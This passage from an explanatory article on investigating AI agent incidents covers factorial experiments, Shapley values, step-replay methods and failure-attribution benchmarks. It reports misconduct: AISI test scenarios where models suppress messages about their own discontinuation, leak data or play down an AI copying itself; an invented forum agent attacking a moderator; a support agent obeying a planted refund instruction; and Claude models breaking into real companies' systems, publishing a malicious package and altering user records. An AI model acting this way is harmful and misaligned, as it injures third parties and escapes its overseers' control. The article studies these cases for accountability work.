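These percentages depend partly on which models were compared. When all five were included, changing the model affected scores more than changing the scaffold on every kind of task, but with only three of them, changing the scaffold mattered more on questions about long patient histories. The scores also measure success at medical work, so the same split may not hold for hostile posts.

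When each combination of two factors gets the same number of runs, the estimate of their interaction has about twice the margin of error of that of a main effect. Measuring an interaction as precisely as a main effect of the same size therefore takes four times as many runs.

### Dividing the joint effect

People usually want one number per cause, which the eight rates do not provide. The most common way to get one is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. The calculation adds the factors to the reference set-up one at a time, credits each with the resulting increase in the rate, and averages each factor's credit over every possible order.

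| Order of adding | Model | Persona file | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, persona, peers | 0.02 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Model, peers, persona | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.02 |
| Persona, model, peers | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Persona, peers, model | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Peers, model, persona | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Peers, persona, model | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.223** | **0.263** | **0.113** |

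Each row sums to 0.60, so the averages do too, apart from rounding. In general, for n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in S, and v(S) is the rate when only the factors in S are at the incident's setting. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With three factors it is 1/3 when S is empty or contains both others, and 1/6 when S contains one. So:

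- φ(model) = 0.02/3 + 0.26/6 + 0.04/6 + 0.50/3 = 0.223
- φ(persona) = 0.04/3 + 0.28/6 + 0.10/6 + 0.56/3 = 0.263
- φ(peers) = 0/3 + 0.02/6 + 0.06/6 + 0.30/3 = 0.113

Splitting every joint effect equally among the factors it needs gives the same result. The model alone produces 0.02. Combining it with the persona file adds 0.24, combining it with the peers adds 0.02, and having all three together adds a further 0.22. The model is credited with all of the first amount, half of each of the next two and a third of the last, for a total of 0.223.

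*AgentSHAP* (2025), which scores the importance of an agent's tools in this way, calls the Shapley value the only fair method because no other rule meets four conditions. The shares must sum to the total. Factors that contribute equally must get equal shares. A factor that never changes the outcome must get zero. If two outcomes are added together, each factor's shares must be added too. The mathematics is sound, but an investigator still has to decide whether these are the right conditions. The eight rates don't establish that the model and the persona file should each get half of the 0.24 that needed both.

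The rates are also estimates. *llmSHAP* (2025) discusses two ways of handling a model that answers differently each time. Storing one answer per combination guarantees that the shares obey the rules, but the shares then depend on which answer happened to be drawn. Sampling each combination repeatedly gives a more stable estimate of its average. In the invented example, with 100 runs of each combination (800 in total), the persona file's lead of 0.04 over the model would have a margin of error of about 0.042, so the investigator still couldn't be confident which of the two had the larger share.

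### Reading the shares

The persona file's 44% share of the total doesn't mean that the file caused 44% of the harmful posts, or that neutralising it would prevent 44% of them. In the table of rates, neutralising the file lowers the rate from 0.60 to 0.04, which prevents 93% of the harmful posts. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar confusion in epidemiology, where some people use attributable shares to summarise what they know about a disease's causes, with no intervention in mind.

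The shares also depend on the reference settings. If the investigator had compared M with another model that behaves identically, M's share would have been zero, the persona file's would have risen to 0.42 and the peers' to 0.16, even though the incident was the same.

In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared removing an agent from a team, replacing its model and improving its prompt, to test how much the choice of change affects the credit each agent receives. In teams with a coordinator, removal concentrated the credit on a few indispensable roles, while replacing models spread it much more evenly. Removing a coordinator stops the team working, but replacing its model may change little.

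Shares also don't show which fix is best. Suppose two causes together produce a rate of 0.60. Each gets a share of 0.30 whether both are necessary or either is sufficient, but removing just one solves the problem in the first case and achieves nothing in the second. *MeClear* (2026) proves the second result for two redundant harmful memories in an agent's context. Deleting either one alone changes nothing, so testing by removing one at a time makes both look harmless, while averaging over orders gives them equal blame. The averaging flags both memories, but the investigator still needs the individual rates to learn that both must be removed.

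It helps to test the change one intends to make. Lu and colleagues wanted to choose one agent in a team whose prompt they would improve. The team succeeded on 48.0% of tasks when they chose the agent by the effect of the improved prompts, compared with 44.2% when they chose by the effect of removing agents. Choosing by the effect of the improved prompts also used 12% fewer tokens to find the right agent.

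Factors can also influence one another. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) points out that a change of diet prevents some strokes directly and also lowers blood pressure, which leaves fewer strokes for a blood-pressure treatment to prevent. Similarly, a combative persona file may lead an agent to follow more combative peers. An experiment that fixes the peers in advance will miss that part of the file's effect.

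### Objections to Shapley values

Most published criticism of Shapley values concerns their use in explaining a model's prediction from its input features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that they generally fail at this. Their mathematical properties may not match what people expect of an explanation, and they solve a different problem, taken from game theory, from the one people have. The paper supports using them only in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

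*The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a relevant feature can have a Shapley value of zero and an irrelevant one a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, with any number of yes-or-no features, an irrelevant feature can outrank a relevant one. A feature is irrelevant here if it belongs to no minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction.

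Suppose a lamp is on if either of two switches is up, and at present the first is up and the second is down. The first switch guarantees the light, so the second is irrelevant. The usual calculation, which treats an unknown switch as equally likely to be up or down, still assigns the second switch a score of −0.125. This is because the score is an average that includes the case where the first switch is unknown, and in that case learning that the second is down makes light less likely.

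This objection is much weaker against a designed experiment. There, the value of each combination is a rate the investigator measured by running it, not an average over unknown inputs, and a factor that has no effect in any combination gets exactly zero. Similarly, *Metabolic syndrome and liver fibrosis in nondiabetic MASLD* applies the formula to estimated causal effects for 32 combinations of medical conditions instead of to a prediction.

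*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) raises another objection, suggesting that Shapley values mislead partly because they count combinations that ought to be excluded. In a game any group of players can form a team, but some combinations of an agent's parts make no sense, such as operating instructions that refer to a persona file the investigator has deleted. The agent's odd behaviour in such a combination would affect every factor's share. Shapley values also lose information, since one number per factor can't distinguish two causes that are both necessary from two that are each sufficient. Anyone who publishes Shapley values should also publish the rates for all the combinations.

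### Twelve factors in the AISI study

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues), which reports an experiment with many more factors. The researchers studied what makes models take "unsanctioned" actions, which violate norms or human intentions. They varied twelve features of the situation and called six of them strategic, because those six change what a goal-driven system would gain or risk by disobeying.

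| Factor (number of settings) | What varied | Effect on unsanctioned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| *Strategic* | | |
| Goal instruction (2) | Whether the system prompt gave the model a goal | Among the largest |
| Goal conflict (2) | Whether people's aims differed from the model's | Among the largest |
| Threat (3) | Whether the model faced replacement or a milder threat | Direction fairly consistent |
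| Oversight (2) | Whether a person would review its actions | Direction inconsistent |
| Efficacy (2) | Whether the action would achieve anything | Small |
| Reasoning privacy (8) | Whether people could supposedly read its chain of thought | Direction fairly consistent |
| *Non-strategic* | | |
| Anti-misalignment instruction (5) | From encouraging creativity to forbidding misaligned acts | Among the largest |
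| Independence instruction (5) | From acting alone to deferring to people | Among the largest |
| Reasoning instruction (6) | How to think about the task | Usually as instructed |
| Filler (2) | Amount of irrelevant material | Up in Anthropic's models, down in Meta's |
| Date (8) | When the scenario took place | No consistent pattern |
| Reasoning tag (8) | Label for the section where the model reasons | Very small |

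The researchers built eleven environments from six basic scenarios. In one, an assistant sorts messages for a chief executive and can suppress a message that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In others, the model can leak confidential information, fail to send an email as instructed, mark a security alert as spam, play down an incident in which an AI copied itself elsewhere, or recommend deploying copies of itself that cheated in tests. A few factors did not fit every environment. GPT-5 judged each run against a written description of the behaviour.

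The researchers tested 23 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The most capable included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Of the 628,653 runs, 21% contained unsanctioned behaviour. Early versions of the environments typically produced no such behaviour, so the researchers modified them until it appeared. They also used the provocative settings more often than the calm ones. The 21% figure is therefore not an estimate of how often models misbehave in ordinary use.

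Tuning a test scenario until the model misbehaves can bias later comparisons. If someone tunes a scenario containing a threat and then removes the threat, misbehaviour will probably fall simply because they tuned the version with the threat. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning on randomly chosen settings and models.

For the analysis they fitted a logistic regression:

P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b − c₁(F₁) − … − c₁₂(F₁₂)))

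Here b sets the baseline for a given model and environment, and each cᵢ(Fᵢ) is the shift that factor i causes at its current setting. The shifts act on the odds of an action, which are the probability that the agent takes it divided by the probability that it doesn't. The researchers estimated the shifts by Bayesian methods, starting from broad assumptions, and reported 95% intervals.

AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* found that goal instructions and goal conflict each multiplied the odds of the behaviour being measured by roughly 1.5. That would raise a rate of 10% to about 14%, or a rate of 50% to 60%. When either factor had a clear effect on one model in one environment, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time. Whether the action would succeed mattered little, which is some evidence that the models were not choosing actions mainly for their results.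 But the researchers acknowledge that they often mentioned the chance of success only in passing, but described threats and conflicts over several paragraphs.

#### Strategic against non-strategic causes

To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the model's fit to the data. If A′ is the improvement from the strategic factors alone, B′ from the non-strategic ones alone and C′ from all twelve, then

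strategic share = (A′ − B′ + C′) / 2C′

This is a Shapley value with two players. For example, if A′ were 60, B′ 50 and C′ 100, the strategic share would be 55%. The actual share averaged slightly over half and was between 30% and 70% for most of the 17 models with enough data. It showed no clear trend with capability.

In its summary, AISI takes this as support for the view that earlier alarming incidents partly reflected "genuine misalignment in these situations". The paper is more cautious, which seems right. More capable models appeared more sensitive to goal conflict, but much of that came from one environment, in which a manager asks for an urgent email opposing a purchase of chips. The newest Claude models often held the email back and asked for clarification, which may be what a careful assistant should do. When the researchers excluded the four environments where the behaviour was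 easiest to explain innocently, the effects of goals and goal conflict shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, and so did the strategic share.

AISI also acknowledges that a different choice of factors might have produced a different split. The non-strategic group's share would fall considerably if the instructions against misalignment were left out, but very little if the reasoning tag were.

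The split does not separate the model from its prompt either. A goal instruction counts as strategic, even though an operator writes it. All twelve factors are features of the text or the surroundings, and the formula includes differences between models in the baseline b. Those differences were large, with Gemini 2.5 Pro suppressing the message about its own discontinuation in 25% of runs and GPT-5.2 in none of 978.

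The formula has no terms for interactions. The researchers tested only a few, such as whether efficacy matters more when the model has a goal, and none was significant. They expected interactions to be smaller than main effects and to average out across models. That may be true of a broad average, but an investigation of one model in one set-up has no other models to average over. In the few cases they checked, even a version of the formula with extra factors captured only about half of the variation that the settings could in principle explain. Interactions may account for some of the rest.

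### Covering many factors with fewer runs

The settings in the AISI table allow about 7.4 million combinations for each model and environment, so nobody could run them all. Even with only two settings per factor, each added factor doubles the number of combinations. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) needed 32 combinations for five factors, one in the system prompt and four in the user's wording. Twelve such factors would need 4,096.

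In every run, AISI chose each factor's setting at random, independently of the others. Each setting therefore appears with a similar mix of the other factors' settings, so comparing runs with different settings of one factor gives a fair estimate of that factor's average effect. But most combinations of settings never occur, so the data contain little direct evidence about any particular one.

In a fractional factorial design, the investigator runs a systematically chosen subset of the combinations. For example, if the investigator of the invented incident can run only four of the eight, they could test each factor alone and all three together.

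| | Model | Persona file | Peers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effect from all eight combinations | 0.205 | 0.245 | 0.095 |
| Estimate from each factor alone and all three together | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Estimate from the other four combinations | 0.12 | 0.18 | −0.08 |

The first half-sized experiment makes the peers look almost as important as the model, while the second makes them look protective. In both, the estimate for the peers combines their own effect with the interaction between the model and the persona file, and the four rates from either experiment alone can't be used to separate the two. *Effect Aliasing in Observational Studies* (2024) calls such effects aliased, and describes the art of these designs as pairing effects that probably matter with effects that probably don't.

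A better-chosen fraction of the possible combinations separates main effects from interactions between two factors, though it still mixes some of those interactions with one another. With such a fraction, an experiment on twelve two-setting factors needs only 32 combinations. *Causal Inference for Multiple Treatments using Fractional Factorial Designs* (2019) explains that the approach relies on effect sparsity, the assumption that only a few effects are important.

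*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) provides some evidence for that assumption. Liu tested a small Llama model on question answering with all 32 combinations of five scaffold components. A formula with only main effects predicted scores for combinations left out of the fitting better than one that also included interactions between pairs (R² of 0.87 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect). But access to tools had such a large effect that any formula including it would have done fairly well. Liu also reports that some components help in one combination and harm in another. In the first set of 100 questions, adding self-reflection to tools lowered the score by 0.072, but adding it to tools and structured reasoning raised it by 0.054. Averaged over ten sets, that increase was only 0.005, so most of the apparent reversal was chance.

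An investigator can estimate Shapley values from a sample of the possible orders of the causes instead of using all of them. Ferguson and colleagues recommend sampling at least 1,000 orders. Sampling helps with ten risk factors but is pointless with three, which have only six possible orders.

Removing one factor at a time from the full set-up takes even less computation. Lu and colleagues found that it usually ranked agents much as Shapley values did, using between a twelfth and a half of the tokens, but the rankings agreed poorly when two agents did the same job. Asking a language model to predict the effect of removing an agent, instead of actually removing it, took the least computation but worked badly. On a Minecraft planning test, 30% to 52% of the model's predictions were wrong, usually because it predicted that the team would succeed without the missing agent.

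A sensible compromise is to screen many factors with a few runs each, then run every combination of the three or four that seem to matter. The screening should start from the incident's set-up. In the invented incident, an investigator who started from the reference settings would find that peers have no effect and drop them, although removing them from the incident's set-up would have halved the harm. Screening by removal will miss two causes if either is sufficient, because removing just one of them changes nothing. An investigator who suspects duplicates, such as two memory notes about the same quarrel, should remove them together.

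## Replaying a run to find the decisive step

Rerunning an agent with a different persona file or model shows which part of the set-up mattered, but not when the run went wrong. An operator also needs to know when it went wrong to decide where to require approval or how far back to restart. The run often goes wrong before the step that does the harm, because that step only carries out an earlier decision.

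Shah gives the example of a customer-support agent that receives a message with a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The money is sent when the agent calls the refund tool, but that call follows almost automatically from the decision one step earlier.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that the consequences of an early bad decision may become visible only many steps later. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of agents that had to find the region with the highest sales of infant formula. At step 2, one agent fetched a file with the wrong date, but the mistake became apparent only at step 11. A small model that read the log blamed the failure on an obvious coding error at step 6.

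### Asking a model to name the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this line of work with Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents. For each run, three experts identified the agent responsible and the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. This took them 84 hours in total, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They read the logs and did not rerun anything.

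Language models then read the same logs. The best method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, but the best for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time. On logs from a complex hand-built team, no method named the right step more than 8.77% of the time.

*AgenTracer* replaced the human labels with replays. A model given the correct answer proposed a small correction at each step of a failed run, and the researchers let the run continue from there. They labelled the earliest step at which a correction led to success as decisive. They also planted errors in successful runs. They used more than 2,000 examples of both kinds to train a small model to find the decisive step.

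Later methods give the judge more help with the log. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to predict how the run would have gone after each correction, without rerunning it. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses one agent to draw a graph of which steps reused earlier output. A second agent works backwards through the graph and blames an earlier step only if it can confirm from the log that the error came from there.

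| Exact step named on Who&When | Automatically built teams (about 9 steps per log) | Hand-built team (about 52 steps per log) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, Zhang and colleagues | 37.3% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 reading the whole log | 46.4% | 22.4% |
| Imagined corrections, Wang and colleagues (best of six models) | 53.2% | 24.1% |
| Influence graph with Claude Opus 5, Bakish and colleagues | 55.2% | 29.3% |

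The 55.2% was the highest figure reported for the shorter logs when it appeared in August 2026. Much of the progress since 2025 came from stronger models, as Claude Opus 5 scores 46.4% without a graph. On the longer logs, asking Opus 5 about one step at a time gives 25.9%, only two fewer correct logs out of 58 than with the graph. The method of imagined corrections also uses the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have.

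High scores on other data sets can be misleading. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a rule that always names the last step without reading the run. It was right 67% to 96% of the time on the data they examined. In most of the failures in their own collection of customer-service runs, the agent stopped too early, and the labelling convention placed the error at or near the end. Replay could confirm which step put the goal out of reach in only 66 of the 596 failures. On failures of that kind, the last-step rule did about as well as chance.

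Who&When Pro, a larger successor to Who&When, has more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its 12,326 failures were made by planting one error in a successful run and keeping the run only if it then failed. In *RecordRoute*'s (2026) tests, naming the last step as the decisive one was still correct 49.38% of the time. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) describes attribution on Who&When Pro's single-agent runs as nearly saturated. But each of these failures has one planted cause, while a real failure may have several, or none that stands out.

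### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's method, published in June 2026, finds the decisive step by rerunning the agent. It works as follows:

1. Record the run. For every step, save the exact state the model acted from, the action it took and the result the tool returned.
2. Define a bad outcome, preferably with a fixed rule, because a model acting as judge adds errors of its own.
3. Of Shah's five interventions, choose redrawing, which lets the model decide again without changing its situation.
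4. Take each step in turn. Keep all earlier actions as recorded, redraw this one, and let the agent continue to the end. Repeat this many times.
5. Compare the rate of bad outcomes with the recorded run, and compute a confidence interval for the difference.
6. Pick the latest step whose interval excludes zero. This is the last point at which a new decision could still have rescued the run.

Suppose the forum agent's attack on the moderator took four steps, and an investigator replays the run 50 times from each step. The numbers are invented.

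| Step redrawn | What the agent did in the recorded run | Replays that ended in an attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looked up the moderator's old posts | 20 of 50 (40%) | 28–54% |
| 2 | Decided to expose the moderator | 22 of 50 (44%) | 31–58% |
| 3 | Drafted the post | 50 of 50 (100%) | 93–100% |
| 4 | Published it | 50 of 50 (100%) | 93–100% |

A new choice at step 2 prevents the attack in 28 of 50 replays, while a new choice at step 3 or 4 never does, so step 2 is the decisive step.

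Redrawing step 1 prevents slightly more attacks, 30, but it also redraws every later step. Once the model has acted differently at step 1, the recorded steps 2 to 4 no longer follow from the history, so the model has to make those decisions again. Even if it looked up the old posts every time, it would decide again at step 2 and would attack in only about 44% of replays. Redrawing step 1 could therefore prevent more than half of the attacks even if step 1 itself had no influence. For this reason, the method looks for the latest step with an effect, not the step with the largest effect.

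Comparing neighbouring rows of the same table shows how much each step added to the risk of an attack. Redrawing step 2 means continuing from the situation that step 1 produced, so that row gives the risk after step 1. The risk was about 40% before step 1, 44% after it and 100% after step 2. Step 1 therefore added four percentage points, which could easily be chance, and step 2 added 56.

When risk builds up gradually, comparing rows is safer than Shah's rule. Suppose the four counts had been 5, 40, 44 and 50. The rule would pick step 3, because 44 attacks in 50 is still clearly below 50 in 50. But step 1 raised the risk from 10% to 80%, while step 3 raised it only from 88% to 100%. Adding replays can also move the rule's answer to a later step, because smaller effects become detectable.

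Some failures happen only when two steps both go wrong. To test this case, Shah built an artificial three-step model that ends badly only if the first two steps both go wrong. The Shapley values, computed by holding some steps at their recorded actions and redrawing the rest, were 0.44 and 0.45 for the first two steps and about zero for the third. They sum to 0.909, close to the correct total of 0.91.

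That total implies that each of the two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn, since 1 − 0.3² = 0.91. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so it lowers the rate of bad outcomes from 1 to 0.09. Redrawing only the second lowers it to 0.3. These reductions, 0.91 and 0.70, add up to 1.61, far more than the correct total of 0.91. The latest-step rule would select only the second step, although both were necessary.

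**Shah has validated the method only on synthetic models with a known answer.** The results show that the calculations work, but not that the method finds the right step in a real agent's run. The demonstrations with agents use mocked tools. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) also notes that Shah proposes measuring how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions but gives no figure.

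### Resampling real failures

There is better evidence from real runs by a coding agent. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, studied 47 failed attempts to fix bugs in existing software. They restarted the agent from many points in each run and let the project's own tests decide whether each continuation succeeded. For the history hₜ after t steps, they estimated

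V(hₜ) = probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from hₜ with its remaining steps

The loss at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ). This compares neighbouring rows as before, but uses success instead of attacks. Each run took about 331 continuations.

The largest loss typically came early, 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came at or before the agent's first edit to the code. The step usually only read something, but so did three quarters of all steps. In one task, the agent ran a search at step 6 that led it to the wrong part of the code. Before that step, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded, and after it none did.

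Four language models also read the failed runs and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 188 answers identified the step where the agent's chance of success fell most. Researchers tested some of the named steps and found no fall at two thirds of them. A human annotator did only a little better, with no fall at 5 of 10 tested steps. The models tended to choose steps where a wrong idea became visible, such as an edit based on it.

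Matching the exact step is a harsh test, however, because many failures have no single decisive step. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell over several steps, none of which accounted for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues calculate that repeating their procedure would find the same step only 28% of the time. They could more reliably identify a point of no return, after which they were confident that the agent's chance of success stayed below 15%.

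Resampling also can't identify a decisive step when the outcome was certain from the start. Shen and colleagues used only tasks that the agent solved in two to six of eight attempts, which left 21 tasks out of 150. If the forum agent's set-up made an attack inevitable, every row of the invented table would show 50 attacks, and no step would be decisive. That would suggest the cause was the model, the prompt or the surroundings, and the investigator would have to go back to changing those.

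Once the decisive step is clear, the investigator still has to find out why the agent chose as it did. The forum agent committed itself at step 2, so the investigator can restart there with the persona line replaced or the memory note changed, and compare the rates. Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend this kind of test for any claim that something in an agent's history caused its behaviour. They warn that the edited history has to match the environment the agent finds. If the agent deleted a file by mistake, an investigator who removes the deletion from the history must also restore the file, or the agent will face a situation that could not have arisen.

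Another way to test a diagnosis is to act on it. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) have a model read a failed run and replace one action, after which the original agent carries on. The score is

success rate after the replacement − success rate after repeating the original action

with five continuations for each. The second term acts as a placebo, because an agent may succeed on a second attempt without any help. On 62 failures in a simulated retailer's back office, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Making one strong model intervene only at the last step cost it 17.1 points, so naming the last step is a much poorer strategy here than on labelled data. But a replacement that rescues a run doesn't have to be at the step where the run went wrong. A late action can supply a fact that the agent overlooked much earlier.

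### What usually happens and what would have happened this time

All of these replays show what usually happens when something changes. If the forum agent attacks in 44% of replays with its combative persona file and in 10% with a neutral one, the file clearly raises the risk. But the moderator may want to know whether this particular post would have appeared without the file. Fresh replays can't show that, because they change the random draws as well as the file. Finding out requires changing the file while keeping the random draws from the original run.

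The Gumbel-max method does this by separating the model's probabilities from the chance element. For each possible next token v, the software adds a random number gᵥ to the logarithm of the token's probability pᵥ, and selects the token with the highest sum:

next token = the v with the largest log pᵥ + gᵥ

If the random numbers come from a Gumbel distribution, the software selects each token with exactly the probability the model assigns it. An investigator who has saved the numbers can edit the prompt, recompute the probabilities and reuse the same numbers.

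Take an invented agent with only two options, to attack or to move on. In two separate runs, it attacked under the combative file.

| | Random numbers (attack, move on) | Sums with the combative file | Sums with the neutral file | With the neutral file, the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 1.2, 0.3 | 0.38, −0.28 | −1.10, 0.19 | moves on |
| Run B | 3.0, 0.2 | 2.18, −0.38 | 0.70, 0.09 | still attacks |

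The file made the difference in run A but not in run B, although it changed the probabilities by the same amount in both. Over many runs, 10 of every 44 attacks, or 23%, would have happened without the file.

In *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026) extended this to an agent that acts on its surroundings. Their agent configures a mobile network according to an operator's request, and they asked what would have happened if the request had been different. They reused the model's random numbers and estimated the random conditions in the network with a simulator. Because the "real" network was also a detailed simulation, they could rerun it under the same conditions to find the true answer. Their method's average error in predicting data speeds was 0.15, compared with 0.28 for a fresh rerun on the "real" network. A fresh rerun is a fair sample of what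 usually happens, but here it was less accurate about what would have happened in that particular run.

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, object to reusing the random numbers word by word. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, to hide. If the bear is replaced with a lion, reusing the random numbers makes option 2 more likely again, but option 2 now means facing the animal, so the same token now produces the opposite behaviour. Similarly, in free text, a number that once favoured an insulting word may favour an unrelated word after the sentence has changed.

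Their alternative is to describe the action at a higher level, for example as cautious or brave. They infer the luck from that description, then favour options that fit the same description in the new scene. This needs only samples from the model, whereas the word-by-word method needs the model's internal probabilities. But the answer depends on which categories somebody chooses. If the only categories are "hostile" and "not hostile", the method can show whether the agent would probably still have been hostile, but not whether it would have published the moderator's name.

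The word-by-word method also depends on how the software sampled. If nobody saved the random numbers, an investigator can work out which ones would have produced the recorded text, but many sets would fit, so the method would again give a range of answers. Two ways of sampling can also produce the same probabilities but lead to different answers about a single run.

### What blocks an exact replay

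For an agent on the open internet, an exact replay is usually impossible. Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, list hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits, since the text of a run is not enough to reconstruct them. The forum agent would run into at least five problems:

- **The hosted model varies.** Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model with the same random seed, and none of four repeated calls gave the same output. A model on a system they controlled reproduced all 34 of its calls. Four calls is a tiny sample, but one mismatch is enough to rule out an exact replay.
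- **The model may be gone.** If the provider has retired it, redrawing step 2 with its successor is a model swap, and a different rate of attacks may only reflect the new model.
- **Websites change.** The moderator may have deleted the old posts, or a search for the moderator's name may now return news stories about the attack.
- **Some actions are irreversible.** Restoring the agent's disk does not unsend an email or make people forget a post.
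- **People react differently the second time.** A moderator who has already been attacked will not answer the agent as before, and other agents may have the quarrel in their memory files.

Replay can fail even in a closed environment. Shen and colleagues ran their agent in isolated containers with no network connection and compared the output and the changed files after every step. They could reconstruct only about 74% of the runs, because programs in the others printed different values each time.

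Mismatches between a replay and the original run are also easy to overlook. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved snapshots of 24 states in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random, and restored five copies from each. The copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. Comparing the copies with each other would not have revealed this, because the snapshot left out the position in the sequence of random numbers and all the copies started from the same wrong place. Saving the position removed every mismatch. In another environment, restoring a database had no effect because the software kept using a version in memory, and no error message appeared.

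The remedy is to replay the run unchanged first and compare the replay with the original run, not just with other replays. *VERSE* (2026), which studies coding agents, does a version of this. It replays each successful run and checks that it still succeeds before inserting an error.

How closely a replay must match the original run depends on the question. Finding out what would have happened in that particular run requires the same random events. If the question is what usually happens, replays only need to produce each outcome as often as the original situation would have. In the snapshot experiment, the final result was the same in every state despite the mismatches, but the agent followed a fixed script and retried failed calls. A language model might have responded to a failed call by doing something else.

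### What simulated tool results can replace

Simulated tools avoid some of these obstacles. If the agent makes the same call as in the recorded run, the investigator can return the saved result, even if the website has since changed. A dummy publishing tool that reports success can safely show whether the agent would publish. A fully simulated environment can calculate a reply to any call, including calls that weren't in the recorded run. *ReplayRCA* uses one whose tools always give the same result in the same state, and checks every restored observation against the recording before it changes anything.

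A recording contains no response to a call that the agent did not make the first time. If a redrawn step 1 leads the forum agent to open the forum's rules instead of the moderator's old posts, the investigator has to fetch today's rules, write a substitute or discard the replay. Discarding such replays removes the runs in which the agent behaved most differently, even though it seems like the cautious option. If opening the rules usually makes the agent less likely to attack, discarding those runs will make the attack look more inevitable than it was.

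People are even harder to simulate. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs, a language model played the customer. When they replaced GPT-4o in that role with an open model and left the agent unchanged, the AUC of a detector that tried to identify failed runs from their text fell from 0.805 to 0.547, close to chance. An investigator who has a model play the moderator can learn how the agent treats that imitation, and the result may depend on which model plays the part.

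Saved pages and a dummy publishing tool would probably be enough to study the forum agent's four steps up to the attack, because nobody replied to the agent during those steps. They would be much less useful for finding out whether the agent would have apologised or attacked again once the moderator answered.

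## Investigating with full access: four incidents with Claude models

A provider that investigates its own model can replay a run with the weights that produced it, read the activations and search the training records. Anthropic did all of this after four incidents in 2026 in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published on 9 September 2026, describes the investigation.

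Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had left the internet connection open, although the prompt told the model that it had no internet access. None of the prompts specified which systems the model was allowed to attack. Anthropic had also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks, as it usually does when it measures what a model can do.

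| Model | What went wrong in the test | What the model did to real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It found a route to the internet early on | Published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | The session timed out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional target | Downloaded user records and altered some of them | The company's server stopped responding |
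| An internal research model | The target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated company's system | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally cut off its own target, and the command for giving up did not work | Broke into a third party's machine and read one person's data | The model ran out of tokens |

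Each run involved a single copy of a model working for 10 to 34 hours. (The four do not include a separate incident with Mythos 5 in July, during tests by AISI.)

Nobody would have known about most of this without saved transcripts. Anthropic found three of the incidents in July by scanning 141,006 test runs, and the two affected organisations it had reached by then had noticed nothing. The scan missed some transcripts, and the incident with Opus 4.6 was discovered only in August. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Anthropic has examined the Opus 4.6 incident much less closely, so nearly all the experiments concern the other three.

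### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had read that they had no internet access, and in their chains of thought they kept describing what they found as a simulation. Anthropic accepted that they believed this. It was also somewhat reassured that the internal research model, the newest of the three, had stopped when it realised that its target was real.

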